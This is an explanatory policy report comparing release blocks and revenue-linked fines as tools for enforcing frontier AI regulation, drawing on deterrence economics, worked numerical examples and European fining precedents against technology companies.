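# Blocking AI model releases and fining developers by revenue: two ways to enforce frontier AI rules

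## What it means to block a release or to fine by revenue

Frontier AI regulation is the set of rules that governments apply to the most capable foundation models, called frontier models, and to the companies (developers) that train them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) describes foundation models as general-purpose systems that take large amounts of data and computing power to produce and can serve many applications. Legislators usually define frontier models by the number of arithmetic operations used in training. SB 53, California's 2025 frontier AI law, sets the threshold at 10^26. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) instead defines frontier AI by capability and sets no fixed threshold, because the boundary moves as the technology advances.

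Most of these rules require much the same things. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study from a Washington think tank, compares nine state bills, international codes and company proposals. All of them include four duties: writing a safety framework, publishing at least part of it, assessing a model's dangerous capabilities, and reducing the risks. There is less agreement about what should happen when a developer neglects those duties, or carries them out and the model still looks dangerous.

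A release block is a binding decision that prevents, suspends or reverses the release of a model. A revenue-linked fine is set or capped as a percentage of the company's annual revenue, whereas a fixed penalty has the same monetary cap for a start-up as for Google. A fine punishes a developer for breaking a rule, while a block can stop a dangerous model even if its developer has broken no rule. Legislators therefore have to settle whether a regulator should have the power to block releases and what revenue-linked fines change compared with fixed penalties.

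### From training to release

A model gets its abilities from training, in which the developer runs huge quantities of data through thousands of chips and adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights). Reinforcement learning usually follows, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens the behavior that scored well. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes three stages of a model's life. During research, the company keeps the model in isolated computing environments. During internal deployment, it tests whether the model behaves as intended and monitors it closely. During external deployment, or release, the public can use the model, and misuse at scale becomes a problem.

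A developer can use a model internally for months before releasing it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI used GPT-4 in-house for about six months before the public launch. Anthropic used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, internally from 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing it on 7 April. During such periods, staff may work with a more dangerous version than any customer will see. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) notes that companies often use "helpful-only" variants, which comply with any request, and may let internal systems read proprietary code or launch training runs.

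Internal use also produces evidence that tests do not. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that the company's existing pre-deployment evaluations had missed, and OpenAI suspended access. A regulator relying only on those evaluations would also have missed them.

A government could step in before training begins. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a gradual path in which developers first notify the government of planned training runs, later submit risk assessments, and eventually might have to wait for approval, as the operators of rocket launches do. A government could also require a review partway through training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have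 to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Stopping early prevents a dangerous model from being completed and saves the developer part of the cost of training. However, officials would have to judge a model that is unfinished or not yet started, largely on predictions of what it will be able to do.

Governments have so far mostly asked for information about models in internal use. Delaney and colleagues write that developers covered by SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act must report on the risks of internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Kwon and Casper read a 2025 federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, as starting enforcement only when a system left the company. Regulators also have trouble knowing what to ask about, because a model in internal use has no customers to complain about it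 or journalists to review it.

The next stage is release, which can be limited or broad. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to a small group of cybersecurity partners. A developer that sells access through a paid service keeps the model's weights on computers it controls and can cut off customers' access. Once a developer publishes the weights, it cannot get them back, so a block on an open-weights model works only if it comes before publication. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to shut models down fully in certain circumstances. CSIS found no such requirement in the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York.

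Any block must also specify what it covers. Developers can retrain and adjust an internal model continually, and Kwon and Casper point out that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act defines which changes require a new disclosure between regular reports. An order blocking one model version would have the same problem, because it would need to define how much retraining turns the blocked model into a different one.

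### Three forms of release block

Under an approval regime, a developer may not release a covered model until a regulator approves it. The developer must apply for approval and bears the burden of proof. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) considers three stages at which such a rule could apply: training, publication of the weights, and access through a paid interface. In the paper's account, the developer would have to make its safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, before development starts. This approach comes from fields such as aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration approves the design of an aircraft and then, separately, the manufacture of copies.

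In an approval regime, the developer can't release a model while officials are undecided, so doubt and delay both work against the developer. The standard of proof is therefore critical. OpenAI treats full safety cases as a goal and concedes that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is difficult to foresee. If a regulator required aviation-grade proof today, it might approve nothing, but if it accepted much less, it could end up approving models on the basis of paperwork that doesn't show they are safe.

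Under an agency order, by contrast, the developer may release a model unless the agency forbids it. The agency needs grounds to issue the order, but the order binds immediately and any dispute comes afterwards. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026), would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or limit the development, deployment or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to PolicyRisk, which publishes summaries of bills, a provisional order would last about 45 days and a final order up to 90, with renewal possible.

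A developer under such an order could ask for an expedited hearing, where the Secretary would have the burden of justifying the order, according to Rep. Trahan's office (2026). Ordinarily, a company that challenges a US agency in court has to show that the agency acted unlawfully. The developer would still lose sales from the first day, even if the Secretary turns out to be wrong.

An agency that needs an injunction has to persuade a judge before any block takes effect. The agency carries the burden of proof, and the developer may keep selling the model in the meantime. US courts ordinarily grant a preliminary injunction, which holds while the case continues, only after weighing the applicant's likelihood of winning, the likelihood of irreparable harm without the order, the hardships on each side, and the public interest. Anthropic has proposed court-ordered blocks. As early as June 2026,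 it wanted the US government to be able to stop models with unacceptable risks, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*. The FRONTIER Act also involves judges, but at a later stage, when the Attorney General could sue a developer that defied an order already in force.

The form of the blocking power matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose tests suggest, but do not establish, that a new model could help an amateur make a pathogen. Under an approval regime, the model probably stays inside the company. If an agency must seek an injunction, the model is probably released, because the agency cannot yet meet its burden of proof. An agency order falls somewhere between the two, depending on how readily officials act on a suspicion. Speed also matters for open-weight models, because thousands of people would already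 have downloaded the files if a judge took two weeks to rule.

### What a fine can be based on

The simplest fine is a sum per violation. The total depends on how violations are counted, since a developer that releases an untested model to ten million customers may have committed one violation or ten million. A daily fine grows until the breach ends, which gives the company a reason to end it. The FRONTIER Act combines the two, with fines of up to $10 million per violation per day for breaching an emergency order. A developer that defied a single provisional order for its full 45 days could be fined up to $450 million.

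A fine set as a share of revenue grows with the size of the company. The law has to specify whether it counts the revenue of the subsidiary or the whole group, in one country or worldwide, and from last year or this year. A developer that uses its models only internally may have hardly any revenue, so its fine would be small. Legislators can prevent this by also naming a fixed sum and applying whichever is higher, as the EU does in its AI Act.

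Training cost is a less common basis for fines, though it suits a developer that has spent heavily and sold little. SB 1047 would have used it for violations that caused harm, capping fines at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation and 30% for later ones. A fine can also be based on the harm done or the profit gained. US federal criminal law permits fines of up to twice the gain or twice the loss from an offence. Basing fines on harm is awkward for frontier AI because the rules exist to prevent disasters, and a developer can take a reckless risk without causing any harm to measure. Profit is also hard to measure, because that means estimating what the company would have earned had it waited.

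The invented figures below show the maximum penalties two developers would face for the same offence, a forbidden release that lasts 30 days. The larger company has annual revenue of $20 billion, spent $1 billion on training the model and made $150 million from the release. The smaller has annual revenue of $500 million, spent $200 million on training and made $5 million from the release.

| Basis of the ceiling | Larger developer | Smaller developer |
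|---|---|---|
| $1 million per violation, one violation | $1 million | $1 million |
| $1 million per day | $30 million | $30 million |
| 3% of annual revenue | $600 million | $15 million |
| 10% of training cost | $100 million | $20 million |
| Twice the profit gained | $300 million | $10 million |

The daily penalty is the harshest of the five for the smaller company, but it is less than the larger company's profit from the release.

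The law sets a maximum fine, but a regulator or judge decides the actual amount after considering factors such as how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, whether it was intentional and whether the company cooperated. Appeals can reduce the fine further or delay payment for years. If a regulator fined the larger developer $20 million under the 3% rule, the company would pay 0.1% of its revenue, which is less than it would pay under a daily penalty that a court applied in full. Comparing statutory maximums can therefore mislead readers about which law is tougher. The amount a developer expects to pay also depends on its chance of being caught.

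### How few testing bodies can enforce anything

Blocking a release and fining by revenue both require an authority that can find out what a model does and act on what it finds. Such authorities are rare. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines the rules of nineteen countries and the European Union. It excludes the United States and China because it covers only places where no frontier developer has its headquarters. Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions have a public body that evaluates AI, but of these bodies only the EU's AI Office can act on its findings.

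The UK's AI Security Institute tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities and tries to break their safeguards, but it has no statutory mandate, sees only the models that companies choose to submit, and cannot require changes to them. Schwab and colleagues counted nine dedicated AI regulators in their sample, using a broad definition that includes such institutes, and five of the nine have no enforcement powers. In a wider count of 31 bodies that governments created or proposed specifically for AI, only four have enforcement powers: the EU's AI Office, two bodies in the United Arab Emirates, and a Kenyan commissioner's office that so far exists only in a bill.

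Other bodies in these governments do have enforcement power. Of the 144 bodies in the survey with some role in AI, most of them older ministries and sector regulators, 48% can enforce something, but most of those lack the technical staff. A financial supervisor can discipline a bank for how it uses a model but has no power over the company that trained it. Legal duties are also limited. Of 136 provisions on evaluating AI, only six are in binding law, and only two of those, one in the EU and one in South Korea, apply to the entity that built the model.

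The survey covers enforcement powers of every kind, so the number of bodies that could block a release may be even smaller. Because it records what legal texts provide, it can also understate the pressure on companies. A Japanese expert told the researchers that firms take ministry guidance to mean "obey", whatever its legal status. Qiao and colleagues came closer to measuring control over release. They assessed 24 countries, using data up to the end of August 2026, and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for a group of powers that includes "deployment control capacity".

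In the United States, testing before release is voluntary. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, has evaluation agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to CSIS. An executive order of June 2026 added a voluntary framework under which developers can offer the government a model for up to 30 days before giving it to trusted partners, DW reports. Neither arrangement lets the government block a release, and when it acted against two Anthropic models that same month, it used export controls.

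## How the size of a fine changes a developer's choice

A developer deciding whether to release a model before finishing the required tests can weigh what it would gain by going early against what it expects to pay in fines. The economic theory of punishment starts from the same comparison. In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Becker (1974) assumed that people break the law when they expect to benefit more from it than from spending their time and money on something else.

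For a company, let g be the gain from a violation, F the fine, and p the chance that a regulator catches the company and makes it pay. On average, the violation costs the company p × F. If the company cares only about that average, it obeys the law when

p × F ≥ g, or equivalently F ≥ g / p.

A fine equal to what a developer gains by breaking a rule is too small to deter the violation unless the developer is certain to pay it. If regulators catch one violation in four, the fine has to be four times the gain.

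For example, a hypothetical frontier AI developer, Company A, has annual revenue of $50 billion and would gain $2 billion by releasing a model early, without the tests the law requires. A second developer, Company B, has revenue of $500 million, spends far more than it earns, and would gain $100 million from the same violation. Each has a 50% chance of paying a fine (p = 0.5). To deter them, the fine would have to reach $4 billion for A, or 8% of its revenue, and $200 million for B, or 40% of its revenue.

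The table shows the fine each company would expect to pay, on average, if the regulator always imposed the maximum.

| Maximum fine | Company A (gain $2 billion) | Company B (gain $100 million) |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million, fixed | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |
| 3% of revenue | $750 million | $7.5 million |
| 10% of revenue | $2.5 billion | $25 million |

Only Company A under the 10% ceiling has a financial reason to obey. Better policing would not help in the other five cases. A 3% ceiling limits A's fine to $1.5 billion, and a 10% ceiling limits B's to $50 million, so each company would profit from the violation even if it were certain to be caught.

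More generally, a ceiling of r percent of revenue works only if r is at least the gain, as a percentage of revenue, divided by p. That gain is 4% for Company A and 20% for Company B. A single ceiling can suit both only if gains rise in proportion to revenue, and they often won't for a start-up that is spending investors' money to win customers it does not yet have.

A smaller or later fine might not deter even A. If the regulator imposed half the maximum, A would expect to pay $1.25 billion and would release the model. If appeals postponed a $5 billion fine for five years and A could earn 10% a year on the money, the fine would be equivalent to about $3.1 billion at the time of the decision. A's expected cost would then be about $1.55 billion, again less than the gain.

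The company also has to guess p, the chance that it will be punished. Polinsky and Shavell point out in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (2005), a survey of the field, that people act on the chance of punishment they perceive and may take a long time to notice when the real chance changes. Under a new AI law, developers have no past cases from which to estimate p.

### A fine that matches the harm

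So far, the aim has been to stop the violation regardless of its merits. Economists usually set a different aim because some violations do more good than harm. For example, a developer might release a security model before fully testing it because attackers are already exploiting flaws that the model can find.

Let h be the harm that a violation does to other people. Society as a whole comes out ahead if g is greater than h. The company goes ahead if g is greater than p × F. A regulator can make the two conditions identical by setting p × F equal to h, which gives the standard formula for the optimal fine:

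F = h / p.

A smaller fine leads companies to commit some violations that do more harm than good, while a larger one deters some that would have been worthwhile. Polinsky and Shavell trace the formula to a 1789 work by the philosopher Jeremy Bentham.

When the harm is uncertain, h is the expected harm. Suppose an early release by either company carries a 1% chance of a disaster costing $300 billion. Then h is $3 billion, and if p is 0.5, the optimal fine is $6 billion, which is 12% of Company A's annual revenue and twelve times Company B's.

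Revenue does not appear in the formula, so under the theory the two companies should face the same fine if their models are equally dangerous. One reason to charge large companies more is that they can pay more. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, when h / p exceeds a violator's wealth, the best available fine equals that wealth, so a regulator relying on fines alone should charge richer violators more. Revenue is a crude measure of wealth, but it is easy to look up. Another reason is that revenue may roughly track the gain, which matters to a legislature that considers every untested release unacceptable and therefore aims for a fine of g / p.

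The government could also fine a developer only after a disaster, instead of fining the dangerous act. Polinsky and Shavell compare the two approaches using a company that stores chemicals in a substandard tank, which has a 10% chance of rupturing and causing $10 million of harm. If the company is certain to pay, a $1 million fine for using the tank deters it as well as a $10 million fine for a rupture, and the company is more likely to have the money for the smaller fine. On the same assumption, a fine for Company A's release would need to be $3 billion, and a fine imposed only after the disaster $300 billion. But to set the smaller fine, somebody has to estimate the 1% chance of disaster. Engineers can inspect a tank and compare it with many others, but there is no comparable record of AI disasters.

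Becker noticed that a fine moves money from one party to another, while inspectors, lawyers and courts use up resources. If violators care only about the average fine they can expect, a government can therefore save money by catching fewer of them and fining each one more heavily. A $40 billion fine with a 5% chance of detection would deter Company A just as much as a $4 billion fine with a 50% chance. Frontier AI laws leave little room for this strategy because they cap the fine, F, so regulators have to raise the chance of detection, p. Schwab and colleagues found that most public bodies with enforcement powers lack the technical staff this takes.

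Investigators' mistakes weaken deterrence further. Let p now be the chance of an investigation, and suppose investigators wrongly clear 20% of guilty companies and wrongly fine 10% of innocent ones. Wrongful fines reduce deterrence because a company that obeys the rules may be fined anyway, so it gains less by obeying. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, the two error rates add up, so the effective fine falls by 30%, to 70% of p × F. Deterring Company A would then take a fine of about $5.7 billion, or 11.4% of its revenue, so the 10% ceiling that was enough before would now be too low.

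A law also has to give companies a reason to prefer a lesser violation to a worse one, which economists call marginal deterrence. Suppose Company A has already submitted a false safety report, and the law allows a total fine of up to 10% of revenue for any combination of breaches. If the company expects the maximum fine for the report alone, it won't expect a larger one for releasing the untested model or even for publishing the weights, which is irreversible. Legislators can preserve the incentive by setting lower ceilings for lesser breaches, but companies will then commit more of those breaches. Polinsky and Shavell also suggest putting more effort into detecting the worst violations. Daily fines, as in some US bills, preserve part of the incentive too.

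A regulator can reduce the fine for violators who confess while barely lowering the expected punishment. If a violator faces a 10% chance of a $1,000 fine, the expected fine is $100, so an offer to settle for $99 makes it worth confessing. For Company A, which faces an even chance of a $4 billion fine, the equivalent offer is just under $2 billion. Confession could be especially useful for models in internal use, which outsiders rarely see, because the regulator might learn of a danger in time to limit it.

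Governments tend to fine companies too little. Polinsky and Shavell cite a 1989 estimate that monetary sanctions on corporations averaged 33% of the harm the corporations had caused. The true total was higher, because the estimate left out restitution, civil penalties and private lawsuits. Even so, Polinsky and Shavell judged that fines for corporate health and safety violations were often minuscule compared with the companies' assets.

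### What changes when revenue sets the fine

The most direct analysis of revenue-based fines comes from competition law. *The Distortive Effects of Antitrust Fines Based on Revenue* (Bageri, Katsoulacos and Spagnolo, 2013) studies cartels, groups of companies that secretly agree on prices. Many competition authorities calculate each member's fine from its sales in the affected market, and some, including the European Commission, also cap the fine at a share of the company's worldwide revenue.

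In their model, a cartel sells a quantity Q, receives revenue R(Q) and pays a constant cost c for each unit. The authority succeeds in catching and fining the cartel with probability β, and the fine is a fraction φ of revenue. If the cartel keeps what it earned before the authority stepped in, its expected profit is

R(Q) − cQ − βφR(Q).

The cartel maximizes this by increasing output until the revenue from one more unit equals c / (1 − βφ), instead of c as it would without a fine. A fine on profit would not change the quantity, because the quantity that maximizes profit also maximizes 80% of profit. A fine on revenue acts like a higher production cost, so a cartel that keeps operating sells less and charges more.

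Bageri and colleagues tested this with a simple market in which the price is 100 minus the quantity sold, and each unit costs 30 to make. With a 40% chance of a successful prosecution and a fine of 30% of revenue, the cartel behaves as though each unit cost about 34. It raises its price from 65 to about 67, and consumers lose 11.35% of their surplus, the difference between what they would be willing to pay and what they do pay. If the authority stops the cartel at 70% of its natural duration, the loss is 7.78%. Raising the fine increases the price distortion until the fine is large enough to deter the cartel altogether, so mid-sized fines can do the most damage.

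This pricing result applies only partly to AI, because it requires that the company can lower its fine by changing the price of the illegal product. Company A's fine depends on the revenue of the whole company, most of which is unrelated to the new model, so repricing the model would barely change the fine. If a law instead based the fine on revenue from the offending model, the distortion could return in a worse form. A developer could minimize its fine by giving the model away, or by publishing its weights, which is the hardest kind of release to reverse, and make its money from cloud services or advertising.

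Regardless of prices, a fine set at a fixed percentage of revenue can also take very different shares of the profit from identical offenses, because companies differ greatly in how much revenue they earn per dollar of profit. Among companies that the European Commission had found guilty of joining cartels, Bageri and colleagues found that revenue was 5.8 times profit at Nippon Electric Glass, 12 times at Exxon Mobil, 91.7 times at Unipetrol and 117.4 times at Panasonic. Two companies that made the same illegal profit could therefore face fines that differ by a factor of 20.

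The same applies to frontier AI. It takes a fine of 40% to deter Company B because its gain is large relative to its sales. Bageri and colleagues would base the fine on the illegal profit itself. They argue that economists can estimate such profits reasonably well, as courts already require them to do when assessing damages. The gain from an early AI release is harder to estimate than the gain from a cartel. An economist can compare a cartel's prices with those in a competitive market, but Company B's $100 million might consist mostly of a higher valuation in its next funding round or of customers who would otherwise have chosen a rival.

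Fines based on total revenue can be much larger for a conglomerate than for a specialized company that gains the same amount from breaking the rules. Suppose Company A earns $45 billion from advertising and devices and $5 billion from AI, while a rival earns $5 billion from AI alone. Both would gain $2 billion from an early release. If fines are capped at 10% of total revenue, A faces a fine of up to $5 billion and the rival one of up to $500 million. Bageri and colleagues see no good reason to fine a company more because it sells unrelated products. They warn that companies might stay out of other markets to limit their exposure, though they doubt that this is common. For AI, however, there is a case for counting the whole group's revenue, because its model may bring in money through a search engine or an office suite. A fine capped at 10% of AI revenue would also fail to deter A, since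 it could not exceed $500 million.

The difference gives Company A a reason to reorganize. If the law counts only the revenue of the entity that trained the model, A can put its research laboratory in a subsidiary that sells little. With $1 billion of revenue, the subsidiary would face a maximum fine of $100 million, while the group still made $2 billion from the release. Polinsky and Shavell consider such arrangements and recommend fining the controlling party for at least what its agent cannot pay. Counting the whole group's revenue has much the same effect. A could then move the laboratory outside the group but keep a minority stake and a contract to use the models. Legislators would have to decide how much influence amounts to control.

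Some laws set the maximum fine at a fixed sum when that sum is higher than a percentage of revenue. The fixed sum would have to reach $200 million to deter Company B. A sum that large would also threaten small companies that gained far less from their violations, so the regulator would need discretion to impose less than the maximum. That discretion would make the expected fine harder to predict.

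If the rules apply only to release, a company can also avoid a fine by using the model internally. Suppose Company A could gain $1.2 billion by keeping the untested model in-house and using it to speed up research. With no fines, it would release the model and gain $2 billion. With a 10% ceiling on fines for untested release, it would lose $500 million on balance by releasing the model, gain nothing by waiting, and still gain $1.2 billion from internal use, so it keeps the model internal. The fine prevents the public from misusing the model, but staff may still lose control of it or have it stolen, and fewer outsiders are in a position to notice. Polinsky and Shavell describe the same weakness in pollution rules that require a factory to install a scrubber. Regulators cannot check whether anyone cleans it, so the factory neglects the cleaning.

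Heavy fines can also make companies too careful. When a regulator measures compliance imperfectly, a company can reduce its risk of a wrongful fine by doing more than the law requires, and Polinsky and Shavell report that companies will often have reason to do this. Suppose Company A has completed its tests but sees a 5% chance that the regulator will wrongly judge them inadequate. Under a 10% ceiling, that risk costs Company A $250 million on average, so it would spend up to that amount on further tests or delay to eliminate the risk. The same risk costs Company B $2.5 million on average.

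Bageri and colleagues cite work by Katsoulacos and the economist David Ulph, which finds that the best fine is sometimes zero when regulators make mistakes and companies cannot tell how their actions will be judged. They set this result aside for price-fixing cartels, which they assume have no benefits to lose. AI developers differ because most releases are useful. Even so, extra caution is worth more when each release carries a small chance of an enormous loss, and a ceiling that keeps the fine below h / p gives companies too little reason to take care.

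### When a company treats a fine as a price

In an experiment described in *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a small fine made behavior worse. According to the deterrence formula, a fine that is too small may fail to change behavior but should never have this effect. The experiment covered ten private day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. The centers closed at four in the afternoon, and when parents came late a teacher had to stay behind. For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late arrivals. At the start of the fifth week, six centers chosen at random began charging ten shekels, about $2.70, for each child collected at least ten minutes late. The other four made no change. Monthly fees were 1,400 shekels, and a babysitter cost 15 to 20 shekels an hour.

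Before the fine, the six centers averaged 8 late arrivals a week each. The average rose to 16.4 while the fine was in force, from week 5 to week 16. The centers then dropped the fine without explanation, and the average was 18.7 during the last four weeks. In the four centers that never charged a fine, the average fell from 10 to 9.2 and then to 8.3 over the same three periods.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main explanations and could not rule out either. Parents may at first have felt that they were imposing on a teacher's kindness, and then felt free to be late as often as they liked once they were paying for it. Alternatively, the fine may have shown them how lateness would be punished. Nobody had told them what would happen if they were often late, and for all they knew, a center might expel their child. When it introduced a ten-shekel fine instead, they may have concluded that this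 was the worst they had to fear. That would also explain why they kept arriving late after the centers dropped the fine.

The second explanation is easier to apply to AI developers because it doesn't depend on guilt. Without a specific law, a company that released a dangerous model might fear lawsuits, criminal charges or emergency legislation. If a legislature then set a maximum penalty of $1 million, Company A could reasonably treat the fine as a fee for skipping the tests, and a very small one at 0.05% of its gain. A legislature can weaken that inference by stating in the law that other penalties still apply.

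The experiment is limited evidence about companies. The offense was mild, the parents were certain to be caught, and they were dealing with a teacher they saw every day. Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would have reduced lateness. The finding may not hold even for parents. Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2020), in *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, recreated the situation in a survey and found that respondents reacted much as the standard theory predicts. The fines deterred them, did little to displace their social motives, and stopped having any effect once removed. Survey answers are weaker evidence than real behavior, as Metcalf and colleagues acknowledge. Whichever study is right, a $1 million fine is too small to deter Company A, even if it doesn't change the company's attitude.

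### When the harm exceeds everything the company owns

A company cannot pay more than it has. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analyzed people and companies whose assets are smaller than the harm they might cause. Lawyers call them judgment-proof because a court can order them to pay the full amount but cannot collect it. Once the possible harm exceeds a company's assets, a worse disaster costs its owners no more.

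Suppose Company A has assets of $100 billion and Company B has $2 billion, and either would certainly be held liable for a $300 billion disaster. A safety measure costs $50 million and would cut the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.5%. For society, that reduction is worth $1.5 billion. Company B can lose no more than $2 billion, so the measure would save it only $10 million on average, and B would decline. Company A would save $500 million on average, so it would pay for the measure. But if the measure cost $1 billion, A would decline too, although society would still gain.

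Fining the release instead of the disaster makes the required fine smaller, as with the chemical tank. With an even chance of detection, the fine is $6 billion. Company A can pay that, but it is three times what Company B owns. B may respond to the fine even less than its assets suggest. If B will run out of money within months unless it releases the model, a fine can take only what it would have lost anyway, while an early release might save it. Becker's theory allows for people who like to gamble, and a company close to failure can behave like a gambler even if its managers are cautious.

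Debt makes the problem worse. Bageri and colleagues note that if authorities keep fines low to avoid bankrupting companies, cartel members have a reason to borrow more, since a heavily indebted company looks less able to pay. A developer that financed its data centers with loans could also look less able to pay, even if it didn't borrow for that reason.

Governments can require companies to hold a minimum amount of money before they begin a dangerous activity. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that such requirements can improve companies' decisions about whether to take part and how careful to be. They can also exclude companies whose participation would have been worthwhile. A requirement to hold $6 billion would exclude Company B from frontier development and leave only companies like A. Compulsory insurance would let B take part,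 but it encourages care only if the insurer can observe how careful the developer is. Otherwise it weakens the developer's incentive to be careful, because the insurer pays for the harm. The insurer would also need enough money to cover a $300 billion loss.

Polinsky and Shavell would add prison to a fine when the fine alone can't deter. They also see a case for jailing employees even when the company can pay the fine, because an employer can threaten its staff only with lost wages or dismissal. The threat of prison may work well on executives who knowingly release a forbidden model, but it works less well on those who sincerely believe the model is safe.

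All of these measures try to make the developer want to avoid the harm. Polinsky and Shavell contrast this with incapacitation, which removes the ability to cause it. Their main example is imprisonment, but they also include revoking a driver's license or a business's right to operate in a particular field. Incapacitation is worthwhile whenever it prevents harm greater than its cost, regardless of the offender's wealth or the chance that the offender would be caught afterwards. This is the main economic argument for a release block. If the possible harm is larger than anything the company could pay, the government can stop the release instead of trying to set a fine that matches the harm.

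Blocking a release costs whatever the developer and its users lose while they wait. If that is $1 billion and the possible disaster would cost $300 billion, a block is justified whenever it lowers the chance of disaster by at least one in 300, or about 0.33%. This threshold is so low that a regulator would often have grounds to act. It is also very hard to apply, because the regulator would have to tell a 0.2% risk from a 0.5% risk without any similar past disasters to learn from. Polinsky and Shavell observe that the logic of incapacitation could justify locking up people who have committed no crime, if anyone could predict accurately who was dangerous. Blocking a model whose developer has broken no rule depends on the same ability to predict.

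A block also needs some means of enforcement other than fines. If the only penalty for defying the order is a fine, Company B faces the same calculation as before and may release the model anyway. Jailing executives who disobey a court, or ordering the data-center operator to stop running the model, would work however little the company owned.

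## What revenue-linked fines have done in European law

European competition law has capped fines at a percentage of a company's revenue, 10%, since 1962, and three later EU laws that cover technology companies also set caps this way. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, caps fines at 4% for the most serious breaches. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) requires very large platform companies, called gatekeepers, to treat rivals and customers fairly, and allows fines of up to 10%, or 20% for repeat infringement. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create, and allows fines of up to 6%. All four laws base the cap on worldwide revenue in the previous financial year.

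The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the DMA, most of the DSA's rules for the largest platforms, and competition law in major cross-border cases. National regulators enforce the GDPR. Many big US technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the largest cases usually go to the Irish Data Protection Commission. CMS, a law firm that tracks GDPR fines, attributes nine of the ten largest to the Irish regulator.

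### From affected sales to a final fine

A competition fine starts from the sales that the offence affected, which may be a small part of the company's business. LexisPSL's *Fining policy and principles* (2015) sets out the steps in the Commission's 2006 guidelines. The Commission takes one year's European sales of the product concerned (S), multiplies them by a percentage of up to 30% for the gravity of the offence (g), and multiplies again by its duration in years (d). For cartels it adds an "entry fee" (e) of 15% to 25% of one year's sales, so that even a brief cartel is expensive. The result is called the basic amount:

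basic amount = S × (g × d + e)

The Commission then raises the figure for aggravating circumstances, such as a previous offence, and lowers it for mitigating ones. If the result exceeds 10% of the company's worldwide revenue, the Commission cuts it to 10%. It then applies any discount for companies that confessed.

The ceiling affects specialized companies most. Suppose g and e are both 15%. A company that earns all its revenue from selling the cartel's product in Europe would reach the ceiling in the first year, because the basic amount would be 30% of its revenue. A conglomerate that earns 5% of its revenue from those sales would reach it only after more than twelve years in the cartel. A frontier developer that sells little except access to its models resembles the specialized company, so under this formula the ceiling would often limit its fine.

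For a conglomerate, the formula can produce a fine that is far too small to deter. In March 2024 the Commission fined Apple for preventing music-streaming apps from telling iPhone users about cheaper subscriptions elsewhere. The European Commission's *Summary of Commission Decision of 4 March 2024* (2024) shows that officials counted only the commissions Apple collected from the main streaming services. They took 11% of that sum, allowed for a breach of almost nine years, and added 20% because Apple had submitted incorrect information. The result was €41 million, about as much as Apple took in worldwide every hour. The Commission then added a lump sum of €1.8 billion for deterrence, as the guidelines allow, which made the total fine about 45 times what the formula alone had produced.

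The Digital Markets Act (DMA) has no published formula for calculating fines. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Apple €500 million for restrictions that Macfarlanes, a London law firm, considers substantially the same conduct.

The European Commission called the breach serious because it covered the whole EU and potentially affected many of the App Store's 130 million users there. It classed the duration, 13 months, as medium and treated the law's newness as a mitigating factor. Its decision doesn't show how these judgments led to a fine of €500 million. The Commission also maintained that it had no duty to investigate the breach's effects, so the fine has no explicit link to the harm done or to what Apple gained.

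### Large sums and small shares of revenue

The table compares large or prominent fines with the company's worldwide revenue in the preceding financial year.

| Company, law and year | Fine | Share of revenue | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, competition law (Android), 2018 | €4.34 billion | 4.4% | Final at €4.125 billion |
| Meta, GDPR, 2023 | €1.2 billion | 1.1% | Under appeal |
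| TikTok, GDPR, 2025 | €530 million | about 0.4% | Upheld by Irish High Court |
| Apple, DMA, 2025 | €500 million | 0.14% | Under appeal |
| Meta, DMA, 2025 | €200 million | 0.13% | Under appeal |
| X, DSA, 2025 | €120 million | about 5% | Under appeal |
| Google, DMA, 2026 | €890 million | 0.25% | No court ruling yet |
| Google, GDPR, 2026 | €403 million | 0.11% | Under appeal |

The figures for TikTok and X are rough because neither company publishes its accounts. Press reports put 2024 revenue at about $155 billion for ByteDance, TikTok's parent, and about $2.7 billion for X. X's fine is the smallest in the table but the largest as a share of revenue, and it is close to the 6% ceiling if only X's own revenue counts. X merged with Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, in March 2025, and counting the revenue of a wider group would lower the share.

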